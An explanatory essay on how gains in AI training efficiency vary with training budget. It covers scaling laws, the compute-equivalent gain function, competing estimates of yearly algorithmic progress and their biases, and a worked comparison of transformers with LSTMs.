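# Algorithmic efficiency gains at small and large training budgets

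## What it means for an efficiency gain to depend on scale

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less by redesigning the network, changing how it learns, or giving it better data. Researchers who track this progress tend to summarize it as a single yearly rate. A common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability drops to about a third each year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that a proposed international agreement on advanced AI relies on this figure. But the rate is not tied to a particular training budget. Even if it is right for the largest developers, it may not hold for a developer with a ten-thousandth of their budget.

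If efficiency improves threefold a year at every scale, small developers can reach today's frontier mostly by waiting. The gains compound to ten-thousandfold in a little over eight years, so a developer with one ten-thousandth of the largest developer's compute could by then train what only the largest can train today. If some of the savings appear only in very large runs, the wait is longer. Some savings may also shrink as runs grow, in which case small developers have done better than the yearly rate suggests.

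### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule of thumb for language models is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word-sized pieces of text it trains on). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

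People use "small" for training budgets from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP, a millionfold range, so the word means little without a figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports final experiments that took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The largest transformer (the network design behind today's language models) had about 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. That is roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold at 10^20 FLOP and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 three orders of magnitude higher. It lists GPT-4 as the first training run past 10^25 FLOP.

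Lawmakers also use training compute to set regulatory thresholds. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the same figure for New York and Illinois, and adds that only a handful of models exceed it so far.

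| Training compute | Roughly what it buys or marks |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | A hobby run: 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens |
| 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP | A small academic run, like the largest by Gundlach and colleagues |
| 10^20 FLOP | AlphaFold |
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | A bit under two Chinchillas; the cap in the proposed international agreement |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 and above; the EU's line |
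| 10^26 FLOP | The line in California, New York and Illinois |

If the largest developers use 10^26 FLOP for a training run, a developer with a ten-thousandth of that has 10^22 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### Loss and the scaling law

Researchers usually compare two training methods by the loss of the resulting models. Loss is a model's average error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3 on that token (the natural logarithm of 20).

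Loss can't reach zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes in passing. What is left after subtracting this floor is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could still remove. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that the reducible loss falls with training compute in a very regular way, for images, video and mathematics problems as well as other data. Their law is a power law plus a constant:

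L = E + A·C^(-a)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the floor and A is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The scaling exponent a determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute rises. Researchers find the curve by training models of many sizes and keeping the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

The exponents are small. For a modern transformer on web text, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.9, a height of 86.2 and an exponent of 0.093. That formula gives a loss of 4.7 at 10^16 FLOP and 3.7 with a hundred times more compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth, and halving it takes around 1,700 times the compute. Because the exponents are so small, a modest improvement in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute, and a tiny difference between two exponents matters a great deal at larger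 budgets.

The value of E, the loss floor, is somewhat uncertain. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of it for language, even with the largest models of 2020. Later fits on web text mostly put it between about 1.7 and 2.0. The floor is a property of the data, so two methods that use the same data share it. Gundlach and colleagues report that varying it within a reasonable range changes their exponents relatively little.

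Loss is also only a proxy for what people care about. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, meaning a hard metric like loss, from capabilities, meaning the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear abruptly.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements are hard to compare when one is reported as a 0.1 reduction in loss and another as ten more points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common measure. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the training compute the old method (the reference algorithm) would need to match the performance of a model trained with the new one, divided by the compute used to train that model.

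Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. The size of the gain depends on the test as well as the method. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

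Davidson and colleagues took each gain at whatever scale the original experiment used. They knew that a gain can vary with scale. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more. They left open how the gains change with training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function of the training budget. If the new method needs a budget of C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at budget C, then f is the gain function and f(C) is the gain at that budget. The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every budget tested, and scale-dependent if f rises or falls as the budget changes.

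The scaling law shows where the difference comes from. Plot reducible loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and each method gives a straight line whose steepness is its scaling exponent. Suppose the old method has height A1 and exponent a1, and the new one has A2 and a2. Setting their reducible losses equal and solving for the ratio of budgets gives

f(C) = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C^(1 − a1/a2)

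If the exponents match, the power on C is zero and C drops out. The new line is parallel to the old one, shifted sideways, and the gain is the width of the shift. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper, the two lines spread apart, and the gain keeps growing with compute. A smaller exponent makes the gain shrink. (A gain can also vary with compute without a clean change of exponent, as later happened with the split of a budget between model size and data.)

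Three invented methods illustrate this. Method X saves 3x at every budget. Method Y saves 3x at 10^18 FLOP, and its saving doubles with every hundredfold rise in compute. Method Z saves 12x at 10^18 FLOP, and its saving halves with every hundredfold rise. The budgets in the table are those of the old method.

| Old method's budget | Gain from X | Gain from Y | Gain from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3x | 3x | 12x |
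| 10^20 FLOP | 3x | 6x | 6x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3x | 12x | 3x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3x | 24x | 1.5x |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3x | 48x | 0.75x |

A researcher who tests methods X, Y and Z only at 10^18 FLOP would see the same gain from X and Y and choose Z over both. At 10^20 FLOP, Y and Z appear to give the same gain. Somewhere above 10^25 FLOP, the gain from Z drops below 1, so Z needs more compute than the old method and a sensible developer would stop using it.

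All of these shapes are plausible. The transformer's measured lead over the older recurrent networks behaves like Y. Filtering out low-quality training data may behave like Z. Forethought cites work claiming that filtering helps at small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some methods might even start out below 1, and anyone who tried one only on a small run would discard it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which sorts advances by whether they depend on compute, allows for advances that hurt at the baseline budget and give large benefits at bigger budgets.

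A small difference between the old and new exponents is enough to make Y's gain grow as it does. With an old exponent of 0.085 and a new one of 0.100, the power on C is 0.15, so a hundredfold rise in compute doubles the gain. This also means that a small error in the exponent can greatly change the estimated gain at large budgets. If the new exponent is really 0.095 and the gain at 10^18 FLOP is still 3x, the gain at 10^26 FLOP is about 21x instead of 48x.

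Errors of this sort are hard to rule out, because researchers usually fit the curves on small runs and then extend them to large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this practice on Chinchilla's loss formula. The formula fitted the full set of training runs well, including the largest. But when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, it poorly predicted runs up to 50 times larger, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened. A gain function therefore deserves more trust inside the range of budgets where it was measured than outside it. Occasionally the gain is undefined, because the old method stops improving and no amount of compute lets it catch up.

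### Cheaper capabilities and better models

So far the gain has answered one question, namely how much less compute a fixed capability needs. A developer with a fixed budget might care more about how much better a model that budget now buys. Pilz and colleagues call the first change the access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect. (They count budgets in dollars, so in their version cheaper chips contribute too.)

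The compute saved at a given loss and the reduction in loss at a given compute are easy to confuse because the same improvement causes both, but their sizes can look very different. On the transformer curve above, method X's 3x gain cuts the compute needed for a given loss by two thirds, but a developer who spends the same compute as before gets a reducible loss only about 10% lower.

When a gain depends on scale, the compute multiplier at a given budget depends on whether that budget is the old method's or the new one's. Method Y needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to match what the old method does with 10^22, so the multiplier is 12 if 10^22 is the old method's budget. If a developer instead spends 10^22 FLOP on Y, the old method would need 1.9 × 10^23 to match the resulting model, so the multiplier is 19. Gundlach and colleagues define C as the old method's budget, while Davidson and colleagues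 start from the new method's. For method X, the multiplier is 3 either way.

Researchers often multiply a budget by the gain and call the result "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter uses the idea but warns that it assumes parallel lines for the old and new methods. If the lines aren't parallel, the multiplier depends on the budget, so developers with different budgets need different multipliers.

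The invented methods X, Y and Z have different effects on the gap between a developer with 10^26 FLOP and one with 10^22, which starts at ten thousand to one. If both adopt X, both have three times the effective compute and the gap stays the same. If both adopt Y, the large developer's effective compute rises about 95-fold and the small developer's rises 19-fold, so the gap widens to about 51,000 to one. The small developer can then train models that were out of reach a year earlier, but it falls further behind. Z increases the small developer's effective compute by a factor of 2.6, but the large developer has no reason to switch, so the gap narrows to about 3,800 to one.

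## How the headline estimates are made

The claim that AI needs about three times less training compute each year comes mainly from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law with a time trend to published results for a few hundred models. Later estimates are mostly higher. Some researchers again fitted a statistical model, while others chose a level of capability and tracked the least compute anyone needed to reach it. Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, calls the two methods "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph" in his essay for Epoch AI.

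Both methods rely on models that developers had already trained, at budgets the developers chose for their own reasons. That makes it hard to tell whether a developer with 10^20 FLOP gains as much efficiency each year as one with 10^26.

### Fitting a time trend to published models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they also had the date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that no single team would dominate the result.

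Their starting point was a scaling law that treats model size and data separately. With N parameters and D tokens of data, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error that comes from having a limited model, and the third is the error from limited data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that parameters and data both become more productive every year, at a steady exponential rate. After t years a model behaves as if it had N·e^(g·t) parameters and D·e^(h·t) tokens, where g and h are the yearly growth rates. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. (They left the floor E out of their main fit because they could estimate it only poorly. Including it made little difference to the result.)

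The yearly rate follows from the published coefficients. With the amount of data held fixed, the data error shrinks by about 3.6% a year. The fitted data exponent is 0.040, so using 2.5 times as much data would give nearly the same reduction as a year of progress. The same calculation for parameters gives a factor of only 1.06, and multiplying the two factors gives about 2.6x a year.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and report that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months at the median, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x. When the researchers pooled the ten best of about 90 versions of the model, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

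The yearly rate is calculated by dividing by the scaling exponent, so if the fit understates how useful extra data is, it will overstate progress. The separate rates for parameters and data are also very uncertain. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. The fit also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, so the 3x includes both.

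Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000x, but nobody observed a saving that large. Ho and colleagues say that even a 10,000x saving appears nowhere in their data, which is unsurprising because observing one would require a model from the early years trained with an enormous amount of compute. They also warn that some older methods may stop helping in large runs and that some recent ones may do little in small runs. They write that their paper offers no compelling evidence that developers can use the full set of modern methods to make extremely small models match much larger ones, a caveat that matters more to a developer with a small budget than the 22,000x estimate does.

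By 2025 the results on Wikipedia text said little about the best models, and newer tests became too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6x a year.

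The estimate depends heavily on which model family the slope comes from. Using the slope from the original LLaMA models gives 5x a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. With the uncertainty in each included, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other method, which needs no scaling law, starts with a chosen capability level. A researcher finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through these models' compute, plotted against release date, is the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check in their 2024 paper. The halving time was 6 months for models about as good as GPT-2 but 15 months for a somewhat different level of performance, so they preferred the statistical fit.

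*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses lines as its main method, on models released from 2023 to 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The MIRI researcher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew lines at twelve levels of the index. The median line fell 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most was about 60x a year. The researcher's overall judgement is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

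These numbers measure something somewhat different from the 3x. They include improvements in post-training (what developers do to a model after the main training run), which the 2024 paper left out. They also measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can use less compute to reproduce what a leading model already does. Followers have advantages over leaders, such as being able to train on the output of the leader's model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the latter's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

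The lines are very noisy because only a few models set each one. At one level, the compute fell at a rate of 30,000x a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. The rate is so high because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for that score, not because the field made a year's progress in a week.

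A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. The researcher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter accepted this but still thought the rate was too high, because developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models do better partly by using more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. The commenter did agree that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

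The table gives the main estimates, with the yearly fall in the training compute needed for the same performance.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, statistical fit | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, statistical fit | 6x | 1x to 50x across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across capability levels |
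| MIRI, lines | 16x (median) or about 60x (weighted) | 2x to 30,000x across capability levels |
| MIRI, researcher's judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho's judgement, in Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |

Ho's judgement covers all training compute, including post-training, and he says it could easily change. His essay also gives a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, from 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains conflict more than those of any other input to his model of AI-driven research, differing by a factor of ten across sources.

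Some figures agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares the 8-month halving time with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3x that Gundlach and colleagues derived in a separate paper on prices. The match is weaker support than it looks because the price figure is for the cost of running models, excluding savings from cheaper hardware, and could easily have differed from the saving in training compute.

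### One invention or many

Ho and colleagues cite a finding that training budgets have doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, or about 4x a year. A typical leading model from 2023 therefore differs from one from 2015 in both its methods and its budget. If an old invention helps more in bigger runs, its benefit will grow as budgets do, and a time trend will count that growth as new progress.

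Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate the problem. In both, the largest training run starts at 10^20 FLOP and grows 4x a year, and both start with an old method whose reducible loss falls with a scaling exponent of 0.06.

In the many-inventions world, researchers find something new every year that doubles efficiency at every budget. In the one-invention world, they find one method in year 0 and nothing after that. That method is no better than the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its scaling exponent is 0.09, so its gain doubles each time the budget quadruples. The budgets in the table are those of the new methods.

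| Year | Largest budget | Reducible loss of the largest run, both worlds | Gain in the largest run, both worlds | Gain at 10^20 FLOP, many inventions | Gain at 10^20 FLOP, one invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 FLOP | 2.00 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.56 | 4x | 4x | 1x |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.21 | 16x | 16x | 1x |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.95 | 64x | 64x | 1x |
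| 8 | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.74 | 256x | 256x | 1x |

A researcher who sees only the largest runs gets the same data in the many-inventions world and the one-invention world. Knowing how the old method scales, the researcher would report in either case that algorithms improve by 2x a year. That is true for every developer in the many-inventions world, but in the one-invention world a developer who stays at 10^20 FLOP has gained nothing in eight years. If budgets stop growing, the gains also stop immediately in the one-invention world, while they continue in the many-inventions world.

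A single small run using the best available method could distinguish the two worlds. In year 8, such a run on 10^20 FLOP would reach a reducible loss of 1.43 in the many-inventions world and 2.00 in the one-invention world. Real datasets include small runs, and the 231 models in the 2024 paper span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. But the results are noisy, and the small runs may not use the best methods of their year. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model in which the scaling exponents change over time. These explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for their preferred version. It is therefore hard to tell from their data whether there was a steady yearly gain at every budget or a change in how models scale.

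The Rosetta Stone paper shows that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on how gains are divided between time and compute. When Ho and colleagues estimated the value of compute from all their models at once, they got a yearly rate of 2.7x. They expected this to be too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression on compute and date together gave 20x.

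Their main method, which gave 6x, avoids part of the problem by comparing models within a family, where the recipe stays the same as compute rises. It still applies one slope k to every year and every budget. If newer recipes make better use of extra compute, the difference will appear in the fit as a rise in b. The authors acknowledge that the rate might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they lack the data to test this. The three families give no clear evidence either way. The slope was about the same for the first two and lower for LLaMA 3.1. That lower slope would suggest that newer recipes gain less from extra compute, but the authors cannot explain it and do not trust it much.

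Each line on the graph starts with the first model to reach some level of capability, so it measures the gain only at that model's budget. Method Y from the previous section, for example, has a gain that grows with compute. It cuts the compute needed 48-fold for a level that took the old method 10^26 FLOP, but only threefold for one that took 10^18 FLOP. The lines for these two levels would both be correct, but neither would show the slope of the other.

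The slopes of the lines in MIRI's results vary too erratically across capability levels to show whether they rise with the starting budget. The lines for the four lowest levels also all start with GPT-4, because the dataset has no usable weaker models from before 2023. Training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, one of the largest budgets of the time, and the model scored well above the lowest of these levels. These lines therefore show how fast that budget could fall rather than what a small developer gained.

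The real world may have a bit of both. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, which seems far too much for two designs that are not that different. Gains that grow with compute would help explain such a large number, and so would better data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, goes further and suggests that growing budgets may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. But Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which would be strange if a few old inventions explained everything.

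### When developers choose their own budgets

Separating time from scale would be hard even if every developer in a given year used equally good methods. The 2024 model assumes they do, since it treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this assumption could badly distort the result. Some developers have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller tests.

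If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The fit accounts only for the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates yearly progress. The opposite error is possible if a developer with much better algorithms beats its competitors with a modest amount of data and sees no reason to use more. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates yearly progress.

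Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. When better algorithms coincided with more data (a correlation of 0.5), the standard method gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year. When they coincided with less data, it gave 93%. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

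One clue to the actual direction of the bias comes from experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data. They find a data exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit found 0.04. The estimated growth rate is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so using 0.37 instead would cut the rate to about a ninth. The halving time would rise from 8.4 months to over six years, and compute requirements would improve by about 12% a year. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the total saving would be about 3x instead of 22,000x.

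Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike. It may therefore have been hard to tell these laws apart by fitting the data, even without any selection by developers.

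In the Epoch AI essay, Ho grants that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks software improves "several times per year". He notes that different methods, results from computer vision and figures from AI companies all point to rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. He estimates this improvement at 2x to 5x a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among other GPT models.

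The agreement between methods is only moderately reassuring, since they share some data and none of them deals properly with scale. The gpt-oss comparison is stronger evidence because the two models used the same amount of compute, so growth in compute cannot explain the difference between them. Progress of 12% a year would add up to less than a doubling in the five years between the models. A ninefold slowdown therefore looks too pessimistic for recent years, at least if post-training is included. But this is one test at around 10^23 FLOP, and a developer with 10^20 FLOP could have gained more or less.

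Selection also makes it risky to look for scale-dependence in published models. If the best-funded developers have the best methods, gains will seem to grow with the budget even when each method works equally well at every size. Whitfill suggests that researchers could avoid this problem by running experiments and deciding for themselves how much compute each algorithm gets. Or they could keep using published models but look for an outside influence that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

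## From recurrent networks to transformers

Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers train an old and a new kind of network on the same data at several training budgets and compare how steeply the loss falls as the budget grows. The difference in steepness has mattered most in the switch from recurrent networks to transformers.

For most of the 2010s, the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). Transformers, introduced in 2017, replaced them within a few years. The available experiments suggest that this switch saved more compute in larger runs, though the evidence for text comes from tiny models.

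### How the two networks process text

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, it first multiplies every number in the memory by a fraction between 0 and 1, so some of the old content fades. It then computes new content from the token and its own previous output, and adds a fraction of that to the memory. Another set of fractions controls how much of the memory reaches the output, which the network uses to predict the next token. During training, the network learns how to set these fractions, which are called gates.

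Suppose a story introduces a character called Maria and her name comes up again 200 tokens later. To predict the name, an LSTM has to retain it through 200 rounds of fading and overwriting, in a memory that also holds everything else about the story.

A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. In each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values, an operation called attention. A small network processes the result and passes it to the next layer. In the example, a good match between the current query and the key for "Maria" lets the layer draw on information from that token in one step, however many tokens lie in between.

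A transformer can therefore draw on much more stored information than an LSTM. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained were 256 numbers wide and processed 128 tokens at a time. By the end of a 128-token text, each transformer layer has stored a key and a value for every token, or 65,536 numbers in total, while the LSTM's running memory holds 256.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, count about 8u² parameters in an LSTM layer whose memory holds u numbers. Doubling the memory therefore takes about four times as many parameters and four times the compute per token. A transformer's memory grows with the text and needs no extra parameters. But attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the compute for those comparisons.

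Transformers also train faster on modern chips. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats this as the main benefit of the design. Parallel processing surely helped developers train very large models in a reasonable time, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the compute-equivalent gain is measured in operations. It therefore can't by itself explain why a transformer reaches a lower loss with the same FLOP.

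Access to earlier text is a better candidate explanation. A small model has plenty to learn from the last few words. Once a model has learned those patterns, more of its remaining errors may depend on distant text, which an LSTM can use only through its fixed-size memory. If so, extra compute would improve a transformer more than an LSTM. This is plausible, but none of the experiments below isolates the effect.

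### Early signs of a steeper slope

Droppo and Elibol, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, found the difference in speech before anyone measured it carefully in text. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next few slices of a recording. For each network, they plotted the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, and the same loss floor fitted both. Halving the reducible loss took about 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times as much with transformers. With these exponents, the gain formula implies that the transformer's gain doubles with each hundredfold rise in the LSTM's budget, much like the gain of the invented method Y. However, Droppo and Elibol found that the LSTM was better at small model sizes, so someone limited to small models would have had no reason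 to switch.

The study's exponents don't carry over to language models because it modeled sound rather than text and its loss measured errors in predicted sound levels. The study is still useful because a different research team found an effect in the same direction using different data.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates the transformer's efficiency gain for language at 20x to 50x. It classes the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, meaning one that helps mainly at large training budgets.

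That range comes from the training compute reported in the original 2017 paper, which tested transformers on translation. A leading earlier system had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the smaller transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a ratio of 23. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as an earlier system that had used 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. The ratio is higher for the larger transformer, as expected if the gain grows with compute. But two comparisons with different systems can't establish a trend, and the earlier system in the second comparison was an ensemble of several models, so its total includes the compute used to train all of them.

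The researchers also ran experiments, though none with recurrent networks. They trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and tested two less resource-intensive forms of attention that they class as compute-dependent. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52x in the smaller model and 0.96x in the larger. Multi-query attention, which shares keys and values across parts of a layer, had a gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger.

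These results fit the idea that some methods improve efficiency only in larger runs, but they are weak evidence because neither method's gain rose above 1 and there were only two model sizes. The figures are also a bit odd, since both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

### The experiment on text

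Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by training transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 11 million, at eight widths from 32 to 256. They trained all the models on the same sample of C4, a public collection of web text, and split the text into tokens the same way.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can easily spoil such a comparison, because a rate that suits a small model may be bad for a large one and make the resulting curve look too flat. The researchers searched for the best rate at four or more sizes of each design, fitted a trend, and used it to set the rate at all sizes. They put equal effort into tuning each design.

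Their LSTM used a basic design that was available in 2012 and followed a well-tuned recipe from 2017, with one important change. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset, because it did more harm than good when there was plenty of web text.

They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a line to the best results at each amount of compute. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss takes around 1,700 times the compute with the transformer and about 31,000 times with the LSTM.

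The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger for better models. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4, the loss of a considerably better model.

The transformer's steeper slope seems to come from the original 2017 design rather than from later refinements. When the researchers undid several of those refinements to get closer to the original, the line moved but its slope barely changed.

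### The gain at other budgets

The fits give the gain at any budget, if one is willing to extend the lines. The transformer's curve is L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(-0.093). For the LSTM, the exponent and the two measured gains imply L = 1.9 + 40.1·C^(-0.067). The LSTM's smaller height doesn't mean it is better, because the height is just the reducible loss that the line would give at a single FLOP. Putting both curves into the formula for the gain function gives

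f(C) = (40.1/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00027 · C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's budget. Each hundredfold rise in that budget multiplies the gain by about 3.6. If C is instead the transformer's budget, the power is 0.39 and each hundredfold rise multiplies the gain by about 6.

| Training compute C | Gain if C is the LSTM's budget | Gain if C is the transformer's budget | LSTM's loss at C | Transformer's loss at C |
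|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7.9x | 18x | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 29x | 106x | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 104x | 630x | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 380x | 3,800x | 3.2 | 2.7 |

As with method Y, the gain depends on whether the LSTM's or the transformer's training budget is held fixed. A transformer needs about 10^18 FLOP to match the loss of an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP, while an LSTM would need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to match the loss of a transformer trained with 10^20 FLOP.

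The last two columns give a less dramatic picture of the same lines. At equal budgets, the transformer's loss is about 0.6 lower in every row. The compute multiplier grows so much because each further reduction in loss gets more expensive, especially for the LSTM. A developer with a small budget who switched to transformers got about as large a drop in loss as one with a big budget, even though the saving in compute was much smaller. (As a share of the reducible loss, the drop does grow, from less than a fifth at 10^16 FLOP to about two fifths at 10^22.)

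The lines also illustrate the one-invention world from the previous section. If developers only trained the same transformer on budgets that grow 4.2x a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, its gain over the LSTM would rise by about 75% a year, but its gain over the previous year's transformer would stay at 1x, meaning no improvement.

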